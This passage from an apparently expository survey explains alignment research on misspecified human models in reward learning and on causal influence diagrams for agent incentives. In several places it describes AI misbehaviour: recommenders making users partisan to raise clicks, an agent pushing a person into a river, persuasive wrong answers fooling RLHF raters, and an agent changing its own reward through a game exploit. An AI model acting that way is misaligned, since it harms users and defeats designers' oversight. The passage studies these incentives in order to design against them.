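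The usual remedy for this kind of problem is a simplicity prior, which halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. It fails here because some absurd explanations are very short. One assigns reward 1 to whatever Alice does and 0 to everything else, and assumes that she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Under this explanation, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. It is short because it contains hardly anything beyond the information needed to reproduce her behaviour, which every explanation must contain.

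A sensible explanation must also specify which of her actions are mistakes, and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, change how much they will pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the sensible explanation is 100 bits longer than the absurd one, the absurd one is about 10³⁰ times as likely under the prior.

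Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and they support this by pointing out how much judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and even within one person. The argument about mirror images is more secure because it needs only a programming language in which adding two minus signs adds little to a program's length. The simplicity prior then can't strongly favour either version.

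People do work out each other's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to do so, people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what counts as roughly rational that don't come from observation. A designer has to give the machine some assumptions of this kind. The assumption that people don't systematically choose what they like least is easy to specify and removes the mirror images, but it's much harder to specify when a skipped gym session shows weak will and when it shows a dislike of gyms.

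The designer's assumption about how people choose may be false. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans wrote about this problem in a 2017 essay, *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning*. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, cite the essay for the point that human behaviour is so complex that our models of it will probably always be at least somewhat wrong. Designers therefore need to know how wrong a model can be before the machine learns a bad reward function.

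### Which errors are harmless

Let f be the human model the machine assumes and g the way the person really chooses, each a function from reward functions to policies. If the person's real reward function is R*, the machine sees the policy g(R*) and, with unlimited data, learns some reward function Rₕ for which f(Rₕ) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every Rₕ the machine could learn is close enough to R*. They also require that f can produce every policy g produces, and that the machine would learn a good enough reward function if f were correct.

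Their 2022 paper has two standards for "close enough". The weaker one is that Rₕ and R* have the same optimal policies. The stronger one is that they rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the machine can't find or carry out the best policy and has to choose among others. Provided that f meets the chosen standard when it is correct, it is robust to g exactly when g does the same as f would do with a harmlessly altered version of the person's reward function. This gives a complete answer for most of the standard models:

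| Assumed model | The machine learns the right optimal policies if the person | The machine learns the right ranking if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | takes exactly the optimal actions, and every one of them where there are ties | (no guarantee, even if the model is correct) |
| Boltzmann rationality | sometimes takes every action, and takes the optimal ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
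| Maximum causal entropy | (no simple description) | follows the model, with any α |

The Boltzmann model best tolerates wrong assumptions about how people choose. A wrong β that is the same everywhere doesn't affect the ranking of policies, because it only multiplies the learned rewards by a positive constant. No single β describes somebody who is careful at work and careless at home, but the machine still learns the right optimal policies if the best action is the one the person takes most often in every state. That condition excludes systematic mistakes. If Alice usually puts off her tax return and is worse off for it, the machine isn't guaranteed to learn that she would rather have done it.

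None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about the effects of the person's actions. Skalse and Abate found the result about the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose that factor more or less arbitrarily. They supposed that a factor close to the right one would lead to a reward function with similar optimal policies, and left the question for later work.

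### Small errors with large effects

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the two standards with a distance between reward functions. The distance ignores anything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, such as overall scale. It is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and around 0.5 if they are almost unrelated. If the distance is small, optimising one function instead of the other can't lose much reward.

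If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, no guarantee below 0.5 on this measure is possible in any environment where actions make a difference. The same holds if the machine has the wrong probabilities for what follows even one action in one state.

An example based on theirs shows how this happens. Alice can walk straight to her hotel, which is worth 0, or go by way of a café. The walk to the café has reward a and the walk from there to the hotel has reward b, so the detour is worth a + γb. Alice's discount factor γ is 0.90, and her real rewards are a = 1 and b = 0. Rob knows her β and correctly infers from how often she takes the detour that it is worth 1 to her. But he assumes that her γ is 0.91. Any rewards with a + 0.91b = 1 then fit what he sees, including a = −909 and b = 1,000. With the correct γ, those rewards make the detour worth −909 + 900 = −9, which is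 less than the 0 for walking straight there, so they reverse Alice's real ranking.

A smaller error in γ would only require larger numbers. Researchers call this way of moving reward between steps *potential shaping*. Potential shaping never changes which policy is better if both sides use the same γ.

Rob's two mistakes cancel as long as he plans with a discount factor γ of 0.91 in the same streets, so he will recommend the café. They stop cancelling if someone corrects γ but keeps the rewards he learned. Partly correcting a misspecified model can therefore make it worse.

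Errors about the effects of actions work in a similar way. Suppose a person is walking on ice, where a step to the right takes them right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. They get −1 for moving straight right, 2 for either rightward diagonal, and the opposite amounts for moving left. A step to the right is worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, so they tend to go right. A robot that assumes the floor is firm could conclude that moving straight right is worth 1. But it is worth −1, so on a firm floor the person would want to go left.

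Skalse and Abate also consider small errors of any kind in the predicted policy. They prove that no human model can guarantee a distance below 1 if behaviour varies continuously with the reward, as it does in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. If β is 1 and Alice values tea over coffee by 0.02, she picks tea 50.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% if she values coffee over tea by the same amount. An error of one percentage point in the human model can therefore lead the machine to infer the opposite preference.

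This case isn't very worrying, since Alice barely cares which she gets. But the theorem still applies even if all the reward functions have the same overall size, because a reward function can contain large numbers that nearly cancel, like −909 and 1,000.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study the same problem and reach a more optimistic conclusion. Their machine estimates a reward parameter θ by maximum likelihood, picking the value under which its human model makes the observed actions most probable. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the predicted ones, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the estimate θ̂ and the true θ*.

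Their first theorem applies to settings with continuous actions. For any human model and any set of observed actions, one can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by as little as one likes in every state, yet the machine's squared error about that person is more than half of the largest possible. This can happen even when the observed actions are exactly the ones the person is most likely to take.

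In their example, an action is a number from 0 to 1, and θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. The person's behavior matches the machine's model unless θ is almost 0, in which case they vastly overrate a tiny interval around the action 1. When they then choose 1, the machine infers that θ is near 1, although it is near 0.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions in the data. Their second theorem excludes cases like this. It assumes that only one θ fits best and that choices are *strongly log-concave* in θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. The average squared error then satisfies

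‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the divergence between real and predicted choices under the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from two inequalities. Let L(θ) be the average negative log-probability that the machine's model gives to the person's actions. The machine picks the θ̂ that minimises L. Since the curvature of L is at least c, L(θ*) − L(θ̂) is at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖². The same difference is at most D, because no model gives the data a higher average log-probability than the true one.

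The theorem justifies work on better human models, because as D shrinks, so does the largest possible error in the reward. But the bound on the squared error is linear in D, so reducing D to a hundredth of its value reduces the bound on the distance between θ̂ and θ* only to a tenth.

Log-concavity can fail in simple settings, even though it seems as harmless as assuming that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found a violation in a grid of nine cells, where the best move from the middle is up if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

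They also derive bounds on D for particular biases, including a wrong discount factor, but these bounds can be very loose. One of their test environments has five actions, a reward of 3 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.98. If the machine assumes 0.98 and the person's real factor is 0.97, the formula only guarantees that D is below 500 nats. The squared error in that environment can never exceed 9, so this guarantee is useful only if c is above about 110.

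Their experiments are better evidence than these bounds. In three small grid worlds, the simulated person either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, the simulated pilot either misjudged the engine's power or was still learning to fly. The error in the reward stayed small whenever the error in the human model was small.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended not to account properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The machine's human model started as a near-perfect pilot. As the researchers gradually made the model more like the real players, the machine got better at estimating where the player was trying to land.

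### Why the two results differ

Nothing in the two sets of theorems is contradictory. They make different assumptions about which reward functions are possible.

Skalse and Abate mostly allow any reward function. In a class that large, many different functions lead to the same behaviour. If Rob had the right discount factor, he could add 91 to one of Alice's rewards and subtract a suitable amount from the next, and she would act exactly as before. The probability of her actions doesn't curve in that direction, so c can't be above zero and the hopeful theorem doesn't apply.

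In every experiment by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, only one number in the reward is unknown to the machine, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. The café example would be harmless too if Rob knew that b was 0, because he would infer a = 1 whatever discount factor he assumed.

The two groups also measure errors differently. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance because it can misrepresent how much a person's preferences have changed. Doubling every reward can move θ a long way without changing what the person wants, while replacing a very small reward function with its negative hardly moves θ but reverses every preference. Skalse and Abate also object that in most real problems more than one reward function fits the data best, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when to expect log-concavity. Hong and colleagues acknowledge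 most of this, and treat identifiability as a separate question.

Skalse and Abate consider the worst case. The data don't rule out rewards of −909 and 1,000, but a machine with any bias toward simple rewards would choose 1 and 0. They agree that a smaller class of rewards, or a prior that favours likely ones, could avoid some of their negative results. But the smaller class must still contain the person's real reward function.

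Milli and colleagues' simulations supported using a richer reward model, because a machine whose reward model lacks relevant features can override good orders. But a richer model also contains more reward functions that the machine could wrongly infer to make up for an error in its model of the human. A designer who adds features to reduce misspecification of the reward therefore risks making the machine more sensitive to misspecification of the human model.

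### What wrong models cost in experiments

Irrational behaviour isn't necessarily a problem if the machine accounts for it. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates people with various biases and finds that some make rewards easier to infer and others harder. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than any of these differences between biases. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A machine that assumes they can see both infers that the nearer one must be almost as good.

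A machine can also be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a larger, cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

To measure the effect, Freedman and colleagues simulated people who showed a robot a route across a grid with lava. They compared what the robot did after learning with the wrong set of options and with the right set. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, but the averages differed widely:

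- When both sets contained the best route and one set included the other, the average loss was 0.04 if the robot left out some of the person's options, and −0.04 (a small gain) if it added some.
- When the person didn't have the best route but the robot thought they did, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot's set also contained all of the person's real options.
- When the robot made that mistake and also left out some of the person's real options, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7.

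The last case is so bad because the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. In one run, the person had two terrible routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The other route was missing from the robot's list of options. Every alternative on the list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options, which makes this case less likely.

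All of these people at least know what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study people who are still finding out. A person has four options, each of which pays 1 with some unknown probability and otherwise 0. In each of 50 rounds the person suggests an option, the robot decides which option to use, and only the person sees the payoff. Chan and colleagues trained robots to help simulated people with various strategies, then measured how much each robot raised or lowered the total reward:

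| How the person really chooses | Robot knows the strategy | Robot assumes they know the best option and only slip occasionally |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could still turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
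| Near-optimal learning (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot with the wrong model did worse in every row, and in four of the five it was worse than no robot. After watching only five choices, it gave the true payoffs of the first, third and fourth kinds of person a lower probability density than it had before watching any.

In a simpler case with two options, Chan and colleagues prove that the harm can last forever. Suppose the person knows the average reward of one option, tries the other and has bad luck. They go back to the familiar option, and the robot treats this as a settled preference and keeps choosing it for them. Neither of them tries the other option again, even if it is better. A robot that modeled the person as still learning would first try each option a few times, then watch what they suggested.

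A robot that models the person as a learner may still fail to help. In the first row of the table, the robot helped only if it modeled the person's exact strategy, and every other model of a learner made things worse. However, a robot trained for that first strategy also helped the people in the next three rows, so some wrong models are evidently much safer than others. Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people and hadn't yet worked out which people a single robot can help.

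### A learned human model in a large game

Researchers can also train a human model on recordings of people, as *AssistanceZero* does for its Minecraft assistant. Only the player sees the plan of the house they are building. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point. The houses occupy a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells and use ten types of block. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

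Earlier work often modeled people using planning or reinforcement learning, and these models can behave considerably differently from real people. The paper's best human models use piKL, a method that combines imitation of people with a search through possible next moves. Imitation keeps the predictions close to human habits, and the search makes them more purposeful.

The assistant uses a neural network to predict the player's actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions to search for helpful moves. The first test used a simulated player based on imitation and houses that hadn't appeared in training. Alone, this player completed 71% of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, it completed 80% with 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built essentially nothing.

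The assistant trained with this simulated player as its human model, so these figures show how well it does when the model is correct. A study also tested it with real players, who don't follow the model exactly. The assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

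These results suggest, but don't guarantee, that a human model can be wrong in detail and still be good enough, at least when the goal is to build a house and every mistake is visible and easy to undo. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe the method as performing well in practice, and they developed their own algorithms because provably optimal play remained an open problem.

*AssistanceZero* proposes assistance games as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two, and the system learns a reward function from their judgements. The usual formula for such comparisons is the Boltzmann model with two options. It allows for random mistakes but assumes that raters choose the better answer more often than the worse one. *AssistanceZero* points out that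 raters can also be fooled into approving unhelpful answers. If a persuasive wrong answer wins most of its comparisons, more ratings make the system more confident that the wrong answer is better.

The paper argues that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive because they score the assistant on the person's real goal, not the person's approval. This is true in training, where the simulation specifies the goal. With a real user, the assistant has to infer the goal from the user's actions, and it will misread a user who has been fooled unless its model of humans accounts for that possibility.

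## Causal incentive analysis and the assumption of a known graph

Causal incentive analysis relies on a graph that an analyst draws rather than on a model inside the machine, so it applies to neural networks as well as Bayesian learners.

### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines a *causal influence diagram* as a directed acyclic graph with three types of node. Chance nodes represent features of the environment, decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent the quantities whose sum the agent tries to maximise. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the variable before choosing. Every other arrow represents direct causal influence. The paper's results cover diagrams with one decision, which can be the choice of a policy for a longer task.

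In their main example, a system picks posts to show a user and gets utility from clicks. The arrows run

- from the user's original opinions to the system's model of those opinions, and from that model to the choice of posts;
- from the original opinions and the posts to the user's influenced opinions;
- from the posts and the influenced opinions to clicks.

A *structural causal influence model* gives each chance or utility node in a diagram a function that computes the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and from a random input of its own. The random inputs are independent of each other. The decision node has no function until the agent chooses a policy.

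For example, suppose that all users start out moderate, that a run of political posts makes them partisan, and that they click on posts at these rates:

| | Moderate user | Partisan user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical post | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Political post | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Political posts get 0.8 clicks each because they turn users into partisans, while apolitical posts get 0.5. The optimal policy is therefore to show political posts.

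### Four criteria

This system can get more clicks by changing the user's opinions. To define this kind of incentive, let U be the utility under an optimal policy, and let U(X_d) be the utility if the agent made the same decision but the variable X took the value it would have had under some other decision d. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, given what it observes, the expected values of U and U(X_d) differ under every optimal policy. In the example, political posts shown to a user who had stayed moderate would earn 0.4 instead of 0.8, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. If opinions couldn't change, it would do better with apolitical posts.

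Everitt and colleagues give graph-only tests for this incentive and three others. Two of the tests first remove arrows from observations that aren't *requisite*. An observation is requisite if it could give the agent information relevant to its utility beyond what its decision and other observations provide. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how much to eat. It observes the user's step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from that count. The step count is requisite because it is evidence of physical activity, which affects fitness. The distance estimate isn't, because it adds no information to the step count.

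The formal test for a requisite observation is *d-connection*, which traces paths between variables, following arrows in either direction. Knowing a variable in the middle of a causal chain blocks the path, and so does knowing a common cause. If two arrows on the path point into the same variable, the path is blocked unless the agent knows that variable or something it causes. An observation is requisite if an unblocked path connects it to a utility that the decision can affect.

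| Incentive | What it means | What the graph must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better if it observed X before deciding | X is requisite once the analyst adds an arrow from X to the decision |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy responds to changes in X | A directed path from X to the decision, without the useless observation arrows |
| Value of control | The agent could do better if it could also set X | A directed path from X to a utility, without the useless observation arrows |
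| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's decision can affect its utility through X | A directed path from the decision through X to a utility |

The value of information test applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect. In the recommendation example, controlling the user's original opinions would be valuable, but the system has no instrumental control incentive on them because it can't change the past. It does have one on the influenced opinions, since a path runs from the posts through those opinions to clicks.

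Everitt and colleagues prove that each criterion is sound and complete, which means that some model on the graph has the incentive exactly when the criterion holds. Soundness is easy to see for the instrumental control incentive. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X is the same whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from X to a utility, changing X does not change the utility. Either way, U(X_d) equals U in every model on the graph. To prove completeness, they show that whenever a path leads from the decision through X to a utility, one can choose functions that carry the decision's effect along it.

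A negative verdict is therefore much stronger than a positive one, because a missing path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, while a path only makes it possible. If moderates had also clicked on 80% of political posts, the system would have gained nothing by changing their opinions, but the graph would have been the same. Christopher Meek proved in 1995 that almost all choices of numbers make d-connected variables dependent, and Everitt and colleagues suggest in their 2019 paper that a similar result probably holds for incentives. But the graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

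### A redesign and a missing arrow

To remove the incentive to change opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks. A separate predictor estimates how likely the user is to click on each post, given the model of their original opinions. The only arrows into the utility now come from the posts and that model. No path to the utility passes through the influenced opinions, so no causal model on this graph has an instrumental control incentive on them. In the example, the predicted click rate for a moderate user is 50% on apolitical posts and 40% on political ones, so the system shows apolitical posts.

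Suppose the company retrains the predictor every night on the latest clicks and scores the system with the new version. The correct graph then has one more arrow, from influenced opinions to predicted clicks. This arrow restores the path and reverses the conclusion. As users become partisan, the predictor comes to predict 0.8 clicks for each political post, so a system that plans more than a day ahead scores higher by making them partisan. The theorem still holds, but an analyst who left out the arrow would have declared the system safe.

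*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a subtler error that can occur without retraining. Suppose the company trained the predictor once, on records of users whom an earlier recommender had already influenced. The records show that people who started out moderate clicked on 80% of political posts. The company scores the new system on predicted clicks, so the system shows political posts, and its users become partisan too.

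In this case the original diagram has no missing arrow. The prediction for a given user is 0.8 whether or not their opinions change, so U(X_d) equals U and the system has no instrumental control incentive under the definition. Yet it behaves exactly like the system that has this incentive. Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictor must estimate what the original user would click on, for instance by learning from posts that users saw individually, but the diagram is the same whether or not the designers follow this advice.

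Kenton and colleagues show the difference by giving each variable a second node, its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. If political posts had never made people partisan, their click rate in the old records would have been 0.4, and the system would have learned to show apolitical posts. So an arrow runs from the mechanism for opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and another runs from the mechanism for predicted clicks to the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust the ordinary graph criteria only when no arrows lead into the mechanisms of chance and utility variables.

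An analyst can also misidentify which parts of a system are agents. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Paul Christiano pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram treats only the critic as an agent, with the accuracy of its predictions as its utility. In that diagram, neither the state of the environment nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the analyst would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either, when it is trying to influence both. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent gives the right answer.

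### The graph, the agent's beliefs and its reasoning

Incentive analysis combines an assumption about the world with two about the agent. The analyst's graph must match the world, the agent's beliefs must match the graph, and the agent must optimise its utility by reasoning about the effects of its actions. Different conclusions need different assumptions:

| Conclusion | Graph matches the world | Beliefs match the graph | Agent optimises causally |
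|---|---|---|---|
| Changing opinions can't affect the system's utility | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| The system won't try to change opinions | Needed if it keeps learning | Needed | Needed |
| The system will use a variable that has a response incentive | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The first conclusion covers every policy, so it applies even to a very irrational system, but it doesn't predict behaviour. A recommender that learned from real clicks before the company switched to predicted clicks may keep showing political posts, because it still acts on the old relationship. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues note that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on reality.

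An agent with accurate statistics can still go wrong if it confuses correlation with causation. Suppose some users start out partisan and the predictor expects more clicks from them. Their original opinions affect both the predictions and their later opinions, so the system scores higher with users who end up partisan. A system that mistook this correlation for causation would try to make everyone partisan, even though that wouldn't raise its score. The 2019 paper acknowledges that the diagrams effectively assume causal decision theory, under which an agent judges an action by what it causes.

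The third conclusion also needs numbers, because a path only makes a response incentive possible. The absence of a response incentive also doesn't guarantee that the agent will ignore a variable. In another example in *Agent Incentives*, a university's grade predictor observes each applicant's high school and gender, and gender doesn't affect grades. At least one optimal predictor therefore ignores gender, but another equally accurate one might use it, and the criterion can't determine which one training will produce.

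Assistance games require the machine itself to have the right reward class and human model. In causal incentive analysis, an analyst can know that a causal path is absent even if the machine has never represented a user's opinions. This distinction is less clear when the agent must learn how its environment works. For that case, Everitt and colleagues add an unobserved variable Θ, with one value for each way the environment might work, and give the agent a prior over those values. Θ is a hypothesis class, so if none of its values describes the real environment, the policy that is optimal in the diagram may perform poorly in reality.

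### Rewarding only some of an action's effects

The redesigned recommender is a special case of a method that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, as people's political beliefs are. A path-specific objective gives the agent credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. The designers choose a default action ā and estimate the values Z(ā) that the delicate variables would have after it. They then score each action a by the utility it would bring if the delicate variables had those values:

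score(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))]

In a small test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as though the person would stay on the path, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short route.

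An agent with no incentive to change the delicate part may still change it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues say that proving stability is an open challenge, and that earlier proposals of this kind depended on stability without acknowledging it.

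The designers also need the right graph to calculate the score. Even unlimited experiments can't generally determine the score for effects over more than one step without further assumptions, though a simulator can supply those assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues count drawing the graph as one of the difficulties because in real settings "it is unclear how to carve up reality". If the designers assign people's trust in news sources to the ordinary part of the environment, the agent gets full credit for manipulating that trust.

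### What designers can know about the graph

Everitt and colleagues say plainly that the causal relationships must be known. They defend the assumption by pointing out that the analysis needs no numbers, and that much of the graph often follows from the design of the agent and its objective. For example, a company that designed its own reward formula knows whether it uses real or predicted clicks. The 2019 paper adds that analysts can often guess the rough structure with some confidence, and that the tests are simple enough to repeat on several candidate graphs.

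Designers can sometimes make the assumed graph true. The 2019 paper considers a system that earns reward for correct predictions, and could therefore gain from self-fulfilling ones. If it predicts a company's bankruptcy, investors may flee and bankrupt the company. Stuart Armstrong's solution is to toss a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system earns a reward if it proves correct. These rules cut the path from the answer through the world to the reward, so nobody needs to know how investors behave. The rules have to hold in practice, since the path returns if even one employee trades on an answer that was meant to go unread.

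An analyst who is unsure about an arrow can include it to be safe. This is sound for instrumental control incentives, because extra arrows can only add paths, but it doesn't work for every criterion. In the step-count example, adding an arrow from the step count to the decision makes the distance estimate useless and removes the value of controlling it. Even for instrumental control incentives, including too many arrows makes the analysis less useful. If the analyst includes every arrow that could exist between a recommender and its users, paths will run through almost every variable. The analysis then can't show that any design is free of these incentives, because that conclusion depends on knowing that some arrows are absent.

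For a trained network in an open environment, the analyst knows much less about which arrows are absent. The designers know the network's inputs and how they calculate its reward, but not everything its outputs can affect. The 2019 paper mentions that the right sequence of moves can make *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to change its own reward. Few people would have drawn an arrow from the player's moves to the reward mechanism. An agent that searches hard for reward is more likely than its designers to find such an arrow.

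A single graph may also be the wrong kind of model. Everitt and colleagues admit that the diagrams struggle with causal relationships that change. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) considers environments where even small changes in the agent's policy or surroundings alter the causal relationships it observes. It models the world as a collection of graphs, each applying in a different hidden state, and the agent runs experiments to learn which state triggers which graph. An analyst would have to rule out the dangerous path in every graph.

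### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues try to derive the graph from experiments. They define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), so the mouse chooses right. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left and give the mouse time to learn this, it starts choosing left. A rock blocking a pipe wouldn't move if somebody widened the pipe, so it isn't an agent.

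To find the arrows, the experimenters hold every variable and mechanism fixed except two, change one and see whether the other responds. They also need to separate what the agent values in itself from what it uses as a means. The mouse's position is only a means, because the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is when the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. The assumptions include that the agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenters can make each variable depend on its causes in any way they choose.

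This is feasible in a simulator but much harder with people. To test a recommender, experimenters would have to change how users react to political posts and then retrain the system, because a finished network usually doesn't adapt to such changes. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as the agent, but in general not the network it produces.

The experimenters still have to choose the variables. If they leave out the true utility, the algorithm labels that utility's causes as utilities, so experimenters who left out clicks could conclude that the recommender values partisan opinions for their own sake. The algorithm also fails on assistance games, where it attributes all the decisions to a single agent because the person and the machine share a utility.

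### Agents that must have learned a model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, show that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. They also argue that an observer can extract this model from the agent. This is their reply to critics of causal safety methods, who had argued that causal models are too hard to learn.

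The blog post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. An agent that keeps its utility high despite disturbances must know how the utility's direct causes affect it, then how their causes affect them, and so on back through the graph.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In a simple case adapted from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), an agent guesses whether Y is 0 or 1 and earns 1 if it is right. When X is 0, Y is 0 with probability 0.7, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer tells the agent that X will be 0, and that with probability 1 − q somebody will set Y to 1. The agent should guess 0 only while 0.7q is above 0.5, so it switches at q = 5/7. The observer sees the switch and calculates 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7. The same procedure with X set to 1 gives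 a probability of 0.1, so X affects Y.

For small amounts of regret, the error in the extracted model grows in proportion to the regret, and weak arrows can disappear from it. The theorem's other assumptions are more restrictive:

- The environment has a finite set of causal variables that includes all common causes.
- The agent does well under every change in a large family that covers every one of these variables, and it knows which change has occurred.
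- The observer knows the utility function.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect its utility through the environment.

The last assumption excludes the cases that matter for manipulation, because an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions needs a path from the decision through those opinions to the utility. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that it does. The algorithm in their shorter *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* takes the decision's direct effects and the utility's direct causes as given. For the recommender, the arrows from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks are therefore inputs, so an analyst who had missed them couldn't use the algorithm to find them.

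Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Their agent pursues goals made of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer gives it goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and learns from its choice which way is more likely to succeed. From enough of these choices the observer can estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

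√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent that handles goals of 101 steps, and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, must therefore encode a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. But the error bound for a probability of 0.001 is about 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent's model may leave out a rare disaster. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no such model.

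They assume a finite, fully observed environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. This excludes permanent mistakes, such as falling into the pit in the earlier example. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to partially observed environments. According to the paper, though, if every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, and then no observer can recover them from its behavior.

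These theorems support the assumption about the agent's beliefs, since an agent that is competent across enough changes or goals must have a roughly correct model. But someone must first establish that the agent is competent in all of them, including situations nobody has tested. The theorems start from a correct list of variables or states, so they don't help an analyst who never thought of including users' opinions. They also require an observer who can question the agent about every change or goal the proof uses. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an observer who has only a record of the agent's behaviour. They assume that a world model guides the agent, and derive bounds on what anyone can predict about its behaviour in a new environment.

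## Why an agent inside its world cannot assume a complete model

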